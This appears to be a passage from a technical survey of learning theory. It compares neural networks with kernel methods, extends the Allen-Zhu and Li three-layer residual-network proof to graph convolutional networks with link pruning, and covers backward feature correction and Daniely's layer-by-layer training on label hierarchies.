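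These experiments fall outside the theorem's assumptions. Training made 800 passes over the same examples and used momentum (which carries part of each step over to the next), whereas the theorem covers plain SGD on fresh examples. The value $\alpha=0.3$ is also far larger than the theorem allows if one takes its constants literally.

### Small-norm weights that SGD did not find

Some earlier work on separating networks from kernels assumed that training finds the weights with the smallest norm. Allen-Zhu and Li's two-layer experiment, described above, in which the label is a product of six coordinates, is good evidence against this assumption, at least for such targets. Accurate weights with a Frobenius norm of about $9.7\sqrt d$ exist, but SGD did not find weights with both a comparable norm and a small training error.

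If SGD had found such weights, a number of examples proportional to $d$ would have been enough for a small test error. The reason is that the Rademacher complexity of networks with $\|W\|_F\le9.7\sqrt d$ is at most

$$\frac{2\|W\|_F}{\sqrt N}\le19.4\sqrt{\frac dN}.$$

The test error stayed at 0.69 or above for $d=40$ and 5,000 examples, but this is weaker evidence. The complexity bound in this setting is about 1.7. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, a bound this large does not guarantee a low test error, even for small-norm weights with no training error. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million examples.

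There are 3,838,380 ways to choose six coordinates out of 40, so by the kernel bound, a kernel method with 5,000 examples has an average squared error of at least 0.998. The two-layer network's test error of 0.69 is poor, but it means the network learned something no kernel method could have learned from the same amount of data.

### Plain networks and depth

Allen-Zhu and Li left two questions open in 2019: whether plain two- or three-layer networks beat kernel methods, and whether the three-layer residual network beats those plain networks. Their experiments suggested that the answer to both is yes.

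Later work has largely answered the question about two-layer networks and kernels. By 2020, Allen-Zhu and Li could cite proofs that efficiently trained two-layer networks outperform kernels on some targets. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for SGD on two-layer networks to learn functions of a few unknown coordinates. It also uses a dimension count to bound what linear methods, including kernels, can learn. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) shows that linear methods need at least order $d^D$ examples to learn functions of degree $D$ that depend on a few unknown coordinates, for both binary and Gaussian inputs.

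Other results compare plain networks of different depths. Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, study functions that equal 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. Gradient descent learns these functions efficiently with two nonlinear layers, even though the first hidden layer stays fixed, but for some input distributions, standard gradient descent with one nonlinear layer cannot get below a constant error.

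*Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) gives a target that three-layer networks learn efficiently, but for which a two-layer network with error $\varepsilon$ needs a width or a largest weight of at least

$$C_1\exp\!\left(\frac{C_2\log(d\varepsilon)}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\right)=C_1\,(d\varepsilon)^{C_2/\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

The power of $d$ grows as the target error shrinks. Gradient descent with stable steps on a two-layer network of polynomial width would need more than polynomially many steps for any weight to grow that large.

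*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends such comparisons to deeper networks. Its targets start from the same products of pairs as the 30-coordinate experiment, then multiply those products in pairs, level by level. These papers show that depth can help, but they do not compare a residual network with a plain network of the same depth, so they do not establish whether the skip connection itself helps.

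In the two 2019 theorems, the network's guarantee holds for every input distribution, while the kernel bound holds only for certain distributions. Allen-Zhu and Li note that some restriction is unavoidable, because if only a few input coordinates are ever non-zero, both methods learn from a constant number of examples. In 2026, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked more generally whether deep learning's advantage over linear models depends on the distribution. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) cites their open problem and concerns the same question.

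### Better kernels for photographs

Allen-Zhu and Li started from a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which residual networks were 11 percentage points more accurate than random feature kernels and 19 points more accurate than neural tangent kernels. Kernels have since improved. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) built a kernel from the operations of a convolutional network and reached 89.8% accuracy. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the training set 20-fold with altered copies of the images and reached 91.2%, the best result for a pure kernel method at the time.

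Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, went further with a model that learns its kernel from the data. They raised its accuracy from 92.7% to 94.5% by adding noise to the learned kernel matrices during training and making other changes.

| Method | Features | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional kernel, with flipped images (*Neural Kernels Without Tangents*) | Fixed | 89.8% |
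| Kernel with 20-fold larger training set (Adlam and colleagues) | Fixed | 91.2% |
| Deep kernel machine (Milsom and colleagues) | Learned | 94.5% |
| Trained network with the architecture of the 2020 kernel, with flipped images (*Neural Kernels Without Tangents*) | Learned | 93.4% |
| The same network, with flipped, cropped and partly masked images (*Neural Kernels Without Tangents*) | Learned | 96.0% |

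With the same architecture and flipped images as the only data augmentation, the trained network is 3.6 percentage points ahead of the fixed kernel. That is much less than the 11 to 19 points in the 2019 comparison, so part of the original gap came from the choice of kernel. The remaining gap is consistent with a benefit from learning features, and the deep kernel machine's result suggests that models other than neural networks can benefit too. None of these results tests the lower bound directly, because nobody has shown that photograph labels contain high-degree products of hidden coordinates.

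Fixed kernels can also take a lot of compute. Adlam and colleagues report that computing a convolutional neural kernel for all of CIFAR-10 takes around 300 GPU hours, while a standard Gaussian kernel takes less than a minute. In the comparison by Allen-Zhu and Li, a wide residual network trained in 2.5 GPU hours reached 96.27% accuracy.

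## The same argument for graph networks with jumping connections

The proof for the three-layer residual network assumes little about the inputs beyond a bounded length. Sun, Li and Wang (2025), in *Theoretical Learning Performance of Graph Neural Networks*, can therefore extend the proof to graph convolutional networks, which predict a label for each node of a graph from the features of that node and its neighbours. They also ask how much of the graph one can leave out during training, and whether it matters in which layer one does so.

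### Graph convolution and sparsification

The input is a graph with $N$ nodes, each with a feature vector $x_n$ of length 1. A graph convolution layer replaces each node's vector by a weighted sum over the node itself and its neighbours, then applies weights and an activation as usual. In the sum for node $i$, the vector of node $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$, where the degree $d_i$ is the number of links of node $i$, including one to itself.

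Suppose there are four nodes. Node 1 has links to all the others, and nodes 2 and 3 also have a link to each other. The degrees are 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the matrix of weights, called the normalised adjacency matrix, is

$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.29 & 0.29 & 0.35\\ 0.29 & 0.33 & 0.33 & 0\\ 0.29 & 0.33 & 0.33 & 0\\ 0.35 & 0 & 0 & 0.50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Node 1 therefore receives $0.25x_1+0.29x_2+0.29x_3+0.35x_4$. The largest column sum, written $\|A\|_1$, is 1.18. It limits the length of any such weighted sum.

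Stacking many of these layers causes over-smoothing, in which the nodes become hard to tell apart. Multiplying repeatedly by this $A$ pushes every feature towards a multiple of $(2, 1.73, 1.73, 1.41)$, the square roots of the degrees, whatever the original features were. A jumping connection is a skip connection that carries an earlier layer's output past the later ones, which preserves some information from before the repeated averaging. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) proves that connections back to the original input prevent over-smoothing, but notes that other residual connections may not be enough.

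Graph sparsification removes links to save computation and memory. In the example, dropping the links with weights below 0.3 leaves only 1–4 and 2–3. Node 1's sum stays the same if $x_2=-x_3$, because the two dropped contributions cancel, but changes by a vector of length 0.58 if $x_2=x_3$. Heavy pruning of large graphs often has little effect on performance. In *Not All Neighbors Matter*, Song (2026) removed 83.3% of the links in a graph of products, and the accuracy of a graph convolutional network fell by only 0.2 percentage points. In *Scaffold*, Das, Navuluru and colleagues (2026) came close to full-graph performance on 19 benchmarks with 10% to 50% of the links.

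### The network and its target

Let $A$ now stand for the adjacency matrix, with columns $a_n$, and let $C$ be the fixed random output matrix. With the feature vectors as the columns of $X$, the network computes

$$\mathrm{out}^1 = C\,\sigma(WXA), \qquad \mathrm{out}_n = C\,\sigma(WXa_n) + C\,\sigma(V\,\mathrm{out}^1a_n).$$

This is the network of Allen-Zhu and Li with two changes. The weighted sum $Xa_n$ replaces $x$, and the second layer receives a weighted sum of the first-layer outputs of the node and its neighbours. The jumping connection adds the node's own first-layer output to the result.

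The formula has no biases, although the lemma behind the reference weights uses one. Without biases, doubling all the features doubles the output but quadruples a target such as $\langle w,Xa_n\rangle^2$, so the network cannot match that target at inputs of different norms. It is therefore safer to read the theorem as a statement about a network with biases.

The target again has a base signal and a smaller composite signal:

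$$H_{A^*}(X) = F_{A^*}(X) + \alpha\,G_{A^*}(F_{A^*}(X)).$$

Both $F$ and $G$ are sums of smooth functions, as before, but each first averages over neighbours using a matrix $A^*$, the sparse effective adjacency matrix. Sun and colleagues sort the nodes into groups of similar degree, which divides $A$ into blocks. They form $A^*$ by keeping the largest entries in each block and setting the rest to zero. The number of entries kept is $d_1\sqrt{d_i/d_j}$ if the row group's typical degree $d_i$ is larger than the column group's typical degree $d_j$, and $d_1$ otherwise, where $d_1$ is the typical degree of the lowest-degree group.

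The largest weights belong to links between low-degree nodes, so the rule mostly prunes the neighbourhoods of highly connected nodes. If we apply it column by column to a graph with typical degrees of 10 and 1,000, a node of degree 1,000 keeps at most a few dozen links. In a graph where all degrees are similar, the rule saves at most a constant factor.

The rule uses only degrees, so it can remove links that matter for the labels. The best target in the class then fits poorly and OPT is large. The theorem does not rule this out, so its guarantee that pruning is harmless applies only to data for which $A^*$ keeps those links.

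The idea of an effective matrix comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization Guarantee of Training Graph Convolutional Networks with Graph Topology Sampling*. They studied networks without jumping connections and removed whole nodes at random. Their $A^*$ rescales the columns of $A$ but keeps the same number of links.

### Training and the guarantee

At each step, the algorithm draws two sparsified matrices, $A^{1t}$ for the first layer and $A^{2t}$ for the second. It keeps each entry that belongs to $A^*$ with probability $1-p$ and every other entry with probability $p$. The value of $p$ can differ between the layers. SGD then picks a random node from the set $\Omega$ of labelled nodes and updates $W$ and $V$.

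Let $\Delta$ be the largest degree in the graph, and suppose that $\alpha$ is at most about $1/C_s(G)$. Define

$$\epsilon_0=\tilde\Theta(\alpha^4C_s(G)^4),\qquad \epsilon = 10\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\epsilon_0 .$$

For small $\epsilon$, the theorem requires

$$|\Omega| \ge \tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{\Delta^4\,C_s(F)^2\,\|A^*\|_1^4\log N}{\epsilon^2}\right),\qquad T\ge\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{C_s(F)^2}{\|A^*\|_1\,\epsilon^2}\right),$$

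and a width above some polynomial in $C_\alpha(F)$, $C_\alpha(G)$, $\|A^*\|_1$ and $1/\alpha$. If $p$ is also small enough in both layers, the mean squared error over all nodes, averaged over the training run, is at most $\epsilon$ with high probability.

As in the original theorem, an error of order $\alpha^4$ remains however many labels there are. The short form of $\epsilon_0$ omits a factor of $(\|A^*\|_1B_F)^6$, where $B_F$ is the greatest length of the base signal at any node. Raising $\|A^*\|_1$ from 1 to 1.27 multiplies this factor by 4.2. The proof also gives only an unspecified constant in front of OPT, not the 10 in the theorem.

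The number of labels the guarantee requires grows logarithmically with the size of the graph if the largest degree $\Delta$ stays fixed. With a million nodes and $\Delta=10$, the factor $\Delta^4\log N$ is about 138,000. With $\Delta=100$ it is about 1.4 billion, which is more than the number of nodes, so a few highly connected nodes can make the guarantee uninformative.

### What the graph changes in the proof

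As before, the proof uses a coupling lemma, reference weights $W^*$ and $V^*$, gradient bounds, and a sum of squared distances to the reference.

| Part of the proof | Three-layer residual network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer input | $(x,1)$, of length $\sqrt2$ | $Xa_n$, of length at most $\|A\|_1$ |
| Second-layer input | The example's own first-layer output | Weighted sum of first-layer outputs over the neighbourhood |
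| How a change in $W$ reaches the output | Through the skip connection and the second layer | Through the skip connection at the node, and through the second layer from all its neighbours |
| Training data | Independent fresh examples | Labelled nodes with overlapping neighbourhoods |

The number of flipped first-layer neurons does not change, because a longer vector $Xa_n$ increases the neurons' initial inputs and the changes in those inputs during training by the same factor. But the bounds on the outputs and gradients gain factors of $\|A\|_1$.

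The graph network also has the bottleneck between the layers. The second layer receives only $k$ numbers at each node, however many neighbours the node has, so the net argument from the original proof still works, although Sun and colleagues do not write it out.

The proof needs a new step because neighbourhoods overlap. A prediction depends on features up to two links away, so two predictions can share a feature vector if their nodes are at most four links apart. Each prediction can therefore depend on about $\Delta^4$ others, which explains that factor in the theorem, although the count in the supporting lemma is only $\Delta^2$. The proof then uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality for partly dependent variables to compare the error on the labelled nodes with the error on all nodes.

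This inequality applies to a network chosen in advance, but the trained weights depend on the labelled nodes. A complete proof would therefore need a bound that holds simultaneously for all weights within the norm limits. The theorem requires $\Delta^4\|A^*\|_1^5\log N$ times as many labelled nodes as steps, so SGD rarely draws a node twice at the minimum number of steps, and repeated use of the same labels is not the problem.

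### How pruning errors enter each layer

Replacing $A^*$ by $A^{1t}$ in the first layer changes a node's input by a vector of length at most $\|A^{1t}-A^*\|_1$. The first layer can multiply the length of this change by about $\tau_w$, the bound on the norm of its weights, and the jumping connection passes the result directly to the output.

In the second layer, replacing $A^*$ by $A^{2t}$ changes the weighted sum of first-layer outputs. These have length up to about $\tau_w$, so the sum changes by at most $\tau_w\|A^{2t}-A^*\|_1$. The second layer then multiplies this by about $\tau_v$, which is less than 1. Leaving out constants, the total change in the output is at most

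$$\tau_w\,\|A^{1t}-A^*\|_1+\tau_v\tau_w\,\|A^{2t}-A^*\|_1 .$$

The first-layer error also passes through the second layer, but this adds only a fraction of order $\tau_v$. To keep each part below $E$, it is enough to have

$$\|A^{1t}-A^*\|_1\le\frac{E}{\tau_w},\qquad \|A^{2t}-A^*\|_1\le\frac{E}{\tau_v\tau_w}.$$

With $\tau_w=10$, $\tau_v=0.1$ and $E=0.01$, the first layer's matrix may deviate by 0.001 and the second layer's by 0.01. The claim that first-layer deviations do more harm is based on this difference.

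Without the jumping connection, both errors would pass through the second layer and carry the factor $\tau_v\tau_w$. The connection gives the first layer's error a route that avoids this small factor. But the second layer's weights can stay small only because the composite signal is small. As $\alpha$ grows, $\tau_v$ approaches 1 and the difference disappears. Because the comparison is between two upper bounds, it shows that looser pruning in the second layer is safe, but not that an equal deviation in the first layer always does more damage.

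The permitted deviations are tiny. Take 2,000 nodes of degree 200, so that every link has weight 0.005. In the example above, a single wrong entry already exceeds the first layer's limit, while the second layer can afford two per column. The condition on the pruning probability is

$$p\le\frac{dE}{N^2\tau_w}=\frac{200\cdot0.01}{2000^2\cdot10}=5\cdot10^{-8}$$

for the first layer and ten times that for the second. On average, that means 0.2 wrong entries among four million in the first layer and 2 in the second. The theorem itself sets $E=\epsilon_0$, which is stricter still, although $\sqrt{\epsilon_0}$ would do because the error is squared. So the theorem is mainly about training with $A^*$ itself, and says little about random pruning at ordinary rates.

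The proof also has a gap in how it handles pruning. SGD computes its gradients with the sparsified matrices, but the distance calculation uses gradients for $A^*$ and accounts for pruning only afterwards, as a change in the output. This looks repairable, because the sparsified matrices do not depend on the initial weights, so the reference weights should work for them too, and the smoothness of $F$ and $G$ keeps the corresponding targets close to $H_{A^*}$. *Spectral Graph Sparsification Preserves Representation Geometry in Graph Neural Networks* (Krishnagopal, 2026) directly compares training on the full graph with training on the sparsified graph. Under smoothness and boundedness assumptions, the trained weights differ by at most an amount proportional to the distortion of the graph.

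### Experiments on synthetic and real graphs

Sun and colleagues first generated labels from a target of the theorem's form on a graph with 2,000 nodes. The features had 100 coordinates and the labels had 5. The base signal was linear, the composite signal combined sines and hyperbolic tangents, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. They trained directly with $A^*$ and varied the degrees. With a larger $\|A^*\|_1$, the network needed more neurons and labels to reach the same test error, as the theorem suggests.

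They then pruned each layer separately during training, with 1,200 labelled nodes, 50 neurons per layer and $\|A^*\|_1=1.27$. Deviations from $A^*$ in the first layer raised the test error much more than deviations in the second. This experiment comes closest to testing the theorem, because $A^*$ is known and the labels have the assumed structure. But the theorem does not cover this case, because with degrees around 200, $\Delta^4$ is at least 1.6 billion, far more than the 1,200 labels.

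On real data, they used two graphs from the Open Graph Benchmark and networks whose final layer reads the outputs of all earlier layers.

| | Ogbn-Arxiv | Ogbn-Products |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 169,343 papers | 2,449,029 products |
| Links | 1,166,243 | 61,859,140 |
| Task | 40 subject areas | 47 product categories |
| Network depth | 8 layers | 4 layers |
| Layers counted as shallow | First 4 | First 2 |

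In each half of the network, they chose a fraction of the heaviest links, kept those with probability 99%, and kept the others with probability 1%. On Ogbn-Arxiv, raising the fraction in the shallow layers lowered the test error more than raising it in the deep layers. When both fractions were above 0.6, the test error was always below 0.29. On Ogbn-Products, they held one fraction at 0.1 and varied the other from 0.1 to 1, and varying the fraction in the shallow layers again had the larger effect.

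Another experiment on Ogbn-Arxiv supports the preference for heavy links. With half of the links kept throughout, the test error rose as the selection moved from the heaviest links towards the lightest. On two small citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer, keeping heavy links did about as well as methods that learn which links to remove. The networks used on Cora and Citeseer had one hidden layer and no jumping connection, so those results test only the pruning rule.

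The results on real graphs agree with the layer-wise finding but do not test the explanation for it. The networks are deeper than the theorem's, classify instead of predicting numbers, and use dropout and normalisation, which the theorem does not cover. Nobody knows whether the labels consist of a large base signal and a small composite one. More importantly, no experiment removes the jumping connections. Pruning an early layer affects every later layer in any deep network, so shallow layers might be more sensitive even without these connections. Repeating the Ogbn-Arxiv runs without them would show whether the difference in sensitivity between shallow and deep layers shrinks, as the theory predicts.

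## Learning many levels: joint training and layer-by-layer training

The three-layer theorem covers targets built in two stages. Targets with more stages are harder because each layer builds on the output of the layers below it, so an early error can spread upwards. In *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li keep training the lower layers while training the higher ones, and prove that this removes the lower layers' errors. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026), Daniely trains one layer at a time without retraining earlier layers, which works because the training labels include every intermediate result.

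### Layers that square their input

For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, the network of Allen-Zhu and Li computes

$$h_0 = x,\qquad h_1 = x^2-\mathbb{E}[x^2],\qquad h_\ell=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in J_\ell}W_{\ell,j}\,h_j\Big)\quad(2\le\ell\le L),$$

where $\sigma(z)=z^2$ acts on each coordinate separately and $J_\ell$ lists the earlier layers that feed into layer $\ell$. The output is a single number. It adds up the entries of each $h_\ell$, multiplies the sum by a factor $\alpha_\ell$, and adds the results for all layers from 2 to $L$. Squaring doubles the degree of a polynomial, so layer $\ell$ can produce polynomials of degree $2^\ell$.

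The target has the same form, with unknown and much narrower weight matrices $W^*_{\ell,j}$. Its factors start at $\alpha_2=1$ and decrease, so each layer contributes less than the one before. Allen-Zhu and Li call this the information gap, and it plays the role of the small factor $\alpha$ in the three-layer theorem. Something similar seems to hold for the photographs in CIFAR-10, where a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of the images correctly, and going from depth seven to depth eight raises accuracy by less than one percentage point.

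Because the target has only one output, its intermediate features do not appear in the labels. In the three-layer theorem they had to.

### How training higher layers corrects lower ones

Take the target

$$x_1^4+\alpha\,(x_1^4+x_3)^2,$$

a shortened version of an example by Allen-Zhu and Li, and a network whose lower layer produces degree 4 and whose upper layer produces degree 8. Ideally, the lower layer would learn $x_1^4$ and the upper layer the rest. But a lower layer that trains alone fits the whole target as closely as a polynomial of degree 4 can. For some input distributions, this leads it to something like $(x_1^2+\alpha x_3^2)^2$. It has overfitted to a signal that belongs to the upper layer.

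Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and $x_1=x_3=1$. The lower layer outputs 1.21 instead of 1, and the signal meant for the upper layer is $0.1\cdot2^2=0.4$. When the upper layer starts to learn, it can use the flawed 1.21 to produce $0.1\cdot2.21^2\approx0.488$. The signal that distorts the lower layer then shrinks from 0.4 to the upper layer's error, about 0.088. If the lower layer is still training, it can now move to about $(x_1^2+\alpha^2x_3^2)^2\approx1.02$, which reduces the upper layer's error to about 0.008. Each further round shrinks both errors by a factor of about $\alpha$, so the $\alpha^4$ floor of the three-layer theorem disappears. If the lower layer were frozen, its error would stay at 0.21.

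Allen-Zhu and Li call this process backward feature correction. The rounds are only a way to describe it, since SGD updates both layers at every step.

The squaring activation prevents the upper layer of the three-layer network from compensating for an error in the lower one. In the example, only the upper layer can produce terms of degree 5 to 8, so these terms in the labels determine its weights. The same weights also determine the lower-degree terms that the upper layer produces, so it cannot adjust those terms to cancel an error in the lower layer.

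The highest-degree terms alone do not fully determine the weights. For example, $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$ are the same polynomial, so moving a coefficient from one product to the other does not change the network's output. A skip connection from an earlier layer adds mixed terms that lack this symmetry, and the proof uses them to remove the ambiguity.

Once the layers up to $\ell$ have learned as much as they can, the features in a lower layer $j$ match the target's features up to a rotation and an error of order $\alpha_{\ell+1}/\alpha_j$. Suppose the target has three such layers, with $\alpha_2=1$, $\alpha_3=0.1$ and $\alpha_4=0.01$. Training layer 2 alone leaves an error of order 0.1 in its features. Adding layer 3 reduces this to order 0.01, and adding layer 4 leaves only the error of the whole network, which further training can make arbitrarily small.

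Part of the trained weights therefore approaches the target's weights, up to a rotation, unlike in the earlier proofs. Networks with a small error but wrong features may still exist. Allen-Zhu and Li prove only that their training method avoids them.

The lower layer also has to learn its features in a form that the upper layer can use. Suppose the upper layer needs $x_1^4$ and $x_2^4$ separately, but the lower layer's contribution to the label is only their sum. Two neurons could fit that sum perfectly with

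$$\tfrac15(x_1^2+2x_2^2)^2+\tfrac15(2x_1^2-x_2^2)^2=x_1^4+x_2^4,$$

and the upper layer could not recover $x_1^4$ from these two squares. Additional neurons solve the problem. With random starting weights, they learn squares of the form $(ax_1^2+bx_2^2)^2$ with different random $a$ and $b$, and three of these are generally enough to recover $x_1^4$, $x_1^2x_2^2$ and $x_2^4$. The extra width therefore helps the next layer, whereas in the earlier proofs it mainly keeps the network close to its random start.

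### The theorem and its conditions

For inputs from a Gaussian distribution or certain mixtures of Gaussians, the method reaches a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 99%. The number of examples, the width and the running time are polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$. If no target in the class fits the labels perfectly, the error is at most $(1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon^2$ for any constant $\gamma>0$. Kernel methods need at least $d^{c\,2^L}$ examples for some constant $c>0$, which eventually exceeds every polynomial in $d$ if $L$ grows with $d$.

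The version in the main text of *Backward Feature Correction* imposes these conditions on the target, with whole-number constants $C>C_1\ge2$:

- The number of layers $L$ grows more slowly than $\log\log d$.
- Layer $\ell$ has at most $d^{1/C^{\ell+C_1}}$ neurons, and higher layers are no wider than lower ones.
- The singular values of the weight matrices are neither too large nor too small.
- The information gap satisfies $\alpha_{\ell+1}/\alpha_\ell\le d^{-1/C^\ell}$.
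- Apart from links to the input, skip connections reach back only a bounded number of layers.

These conditions make the theorem purely asymptotic. With the smallest permitted constants, $C=3$ and $C_1=2$, layer 2 of the target may have $d^{1/81}$ neurons, so it can have two neurons only if $d$ is at least $2^{81}$, about $2.4\times10^{24}$. The depth condition is similarly strict, because $\log_2\log_2 d$ is only 4.3 when $d$ is a million and reaches 10 only at $d=2^{1024}$.

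The training method is also more complicated than plain SGD. A layer starts training only when the error has fallen below a threshold, and the layers below it continue to train. Each layer has a wide weight matrix and a narrow copy, and a penalty keeps the two consistent. The method adds a little noise to the updates and uses a matrix decomposition to set the narrow copy's starting values.

Allen-Zhu and Li know of no other simple algorithm that learns these targets in polynomial time. They believe, but do not prove, that layer-by-layer training and repeated kernel methods would fail.

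### How far the network resembles an ordinary ResNet

The network is a DenseNet, a design in which each layer can receive the outputs of several earlier layers and has a separate weight matrix for each of them. In an ordinary residual network, the skip connection adds two outputs before a single matrix acts on the sum. Side by side, for a connection that skips two layers, the two designs are

$$\text{DenseNet: } W_{\ell,\ell-1}h_{\ell-1}+W_{\ell,\ell-3}h_{\ell-3},\qquad \text{ResNet: } W_\ell\,(h_{\ell-1}+h_{\ell-3}).$$

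This difference is probably minor, since Allen-Zhu and Li say that sharing the matrix would simplify part of the proof. But an ordinary residual network also computes its prediction from only the last layer, while here every layer contributes directly to the output.

The activation is the most important difference, because the proof separates the layers by the degree of the polynomials they can produce, and ReLU networks have no such separation. But networks with nearly quadratic activations can work well in practice. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a wide residual network with the activation $z+0.1z^2$ and reached 94.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 1.6 percentage points below the ReLU version.

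They also looked for backward correction in a 34-layer wide residual network with ReLU activations, trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They trained only the first 9 or the first 21 layers, then froze some of those layers and trained the rest of the network.

| What they trained afterwards | First 9 layers trained initially | First 21 layers trained initially |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 76.9% |
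| Only the layers above | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| The layers above and the top 4 of the initial layers | 76.2% | 75.9% |
| The layers above and the top 8 of the initial layers | 79.9% | 77.6% |
| For comparison, all layers trained together | 79.3% | 79.1% |

Features that were good enough for a 9-layer network were a poor basis for a deeper one. In the 21-layer case, even retraining eight of the initial layers did not close the gap. The corrections were small, with an average correlation of about 0.95 between a neuron's weights with and without joint training. The correlation with the random starting weights was about 0.05 or less, so this network was far outside the near-initialisation regime. The results agree with the theory, but they do not show that the lower layers had overfitted to signals meant for higher ones, because other flaws in the frozen features could have the same effect.

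### Label hierarchies

Daniely avoids the need for correction by assuming much more informative labels. Each example has $n$ labels, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the network predicts all of them. For a photograph, simple labels might indicate whether a certain pixel is red, while others indicate whether there is a curved line or a leaf.

The labels have to be simple functions of one another. A label $f$ is a polynomial threshold function of some inputs $x$ if a polynomial $p$ of degree at most $K$ satisfies $p(x)f(x)\ge1$ for every possible $x$. The squares of the polynomial's coefficients may add up to at most $M^2$. For example, the label "both $a$ and $b$ are true" has the polynomial

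$$p(a,b)=\tfrac12(-1+a+b+ab),$$

which equals 1 when $a=b=1$ and $-1$ for the three other combinations. It has degree 2, and its squared coefficients add up to 1.

A hierarchy with $r$ levels is a chain of label sets $L_1\subseteq L_2\subseteq\dots\subseteq L_r$, where $L_r$ contains all $n$ labels. Every label in $L_1$ is a polynomial threshold function of the input, and every label in a later set $L_i$ is a polynomial threshold function of the labels in $L_{i-1}$. The learner is given $r$, $K$ and $M$, but not which labels belong to which level.

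The number of levels can be any polynomial in the problem size. Any circuit of polynomial size becomes a hierarchy if the output of every gate is one of the labels. According to Daniely, earlier theorems about SGD covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. Learning this larger class is possible because the labels include the result of every step. Some of these circuits compute cryptographic functions, which are probably infeasible to learn from the final output alone.

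### One convex problem per layer

After the first layer, every layer of Daniely's network has the form

$$z\;\mapsto\;z+W_2\,\sigma(W_1z+b).$$

The vector $z$ has $n$ coordinates, one for each label, and the activation $\sigma$ is bounded, which rules out ReLU. The random weights $W_1$ and $b$ stay fixed, and training changes only $W_2$. Since $W_2$ starts at zero, an untrained layer passes its input through unchanged. An orthogonal matrix turns the last layer's output into predictions.

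While layer $k$ trains, the layers below it are fixed and the layers above it do nothing. The prediction for label $j$ is then

$$\hat f^{\,k}_j(x)=\hat f^{\,k-1}_j(x)+\langle w,\Phi(x)\rangle,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ contains the outputs of the layer's random neurons. This is linear in the unknown vector $w$, and the loss is a convex function of the prediction, so the training problem is convex. Because the output matrix is orthogonal, the problem also splits into a separate one for each label. A small penalty $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes the minimum unique.

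The proof bounds the loss of the trained vector $\hat w$ by comparing it with a reference vector $w^*$. Suppose some polynomial of the current predictions would predict label $j$ well. If the layer is wide enough, there is a $w^*$ of length at most 1 for which the random neurons supply the difference between this polynomial and the current prediction, up to a small error. Training stops when the penalised loss is within $\epsilon/2$ of its minimum, so

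$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat w)\;\le\;\mathrm{loss}(w^*)+\tfrac\epsilon2\|w^*\|^2+\tfrac\epsilon2\;\le\;\mathrm{loss}(w^*)+\epsilon.$$

The argument is much shorter than the three-layer proof because the random neurons stay fixed. It needs no coupling lemma or limit on how far the weights move, and it works with any optimiser that reaches a small enough gradient.

### Why the network needs extra layers

It might seem that $r$ layers should be enough for $r$ levels. After the first layer, however, a prediction may have the right sign and still be far from $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both true, but the network predicts 0.3 for each. Then

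$$p(0.3,\,0.3)=\tfrac12(-1+0.3+0.3+0.09)\approx-0.16,$$

which is the wrong answer for "both are true". With predictions of 0.9, the same polynomial gives about 0.81, which has the correct sign.

Additional layers therefore push correct predictions towards $\pm1$ before the next level begins. The reference for these layers is the polynomial

$$q(x)=1.5x-0.5x^3 .$$

The function $q$ leaves $-1$, 0 and 1 unchanged. Since $q(x)-x=\tfrac12x(1-x^2)$, it moves values between 0 and 1 up towards 1, and values between $-1$ and 0 down towards $-1$. Starting from 0.3, applying $q$ repeatedly gives about 0.44, 0.61, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.996.

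The proof guarantees much slower progress. A trained layer might not apply $q$. The comparison shows only that, apart from small errors, its average loss is no worse than if it did. Daniely uses this to show that each layer multiplies the loss for a label by at most about $e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ can be tiny. Once the average loss is so small that every training prediction must be close to $\pm1$, one more layer learns the next level.

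### How many layers and examples the theorem needs

The value of $\gamma$ depends on two properties of the polynomials. The tolerance $\xi$ is how far the lower-level predictions may be from $\pm1$ while the polynomial still gives a correct answer of size at least 1. The bound $B$ is the largest value that the polynomial may take. Daniely sets $\gamma=\tfrac1{32}\min(1/B,\,\xi)$. For $N$ training examples, the network needs

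$$D>r\left(\left\lceil\frac{\ln(8N/\xi)}{\gamma}\right\rceil+1\right)$$

layers. The probability that it gets at least one label of a new example wrong is, on average, at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{D^2(M+1)^4\,n^{2K+1}}{\gamma^{2K+4}\,N}\right).$$

Every hierarchy has some positive tolerance. After doubling the polynomials, which also doubles $M$, one can take

$$\xi=\frac1{2KM(n+1)^{(K+1)/2}},\qquad B=2M\,(\max(n,d)+1)^{K/2}.$$

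For $n=100$ labels, $K=2$, $M=1$ and at most 100 input coordinates, this gives $\xi\approx0.00025$ and $B=202$, so $\gamma\approx7.7\times10^{-6}$. With a million examples, $\ln(8N/\xi)$ is about 24.2, so the theorem requires $24.2/\gamma\approx3.1$ million layers per level.

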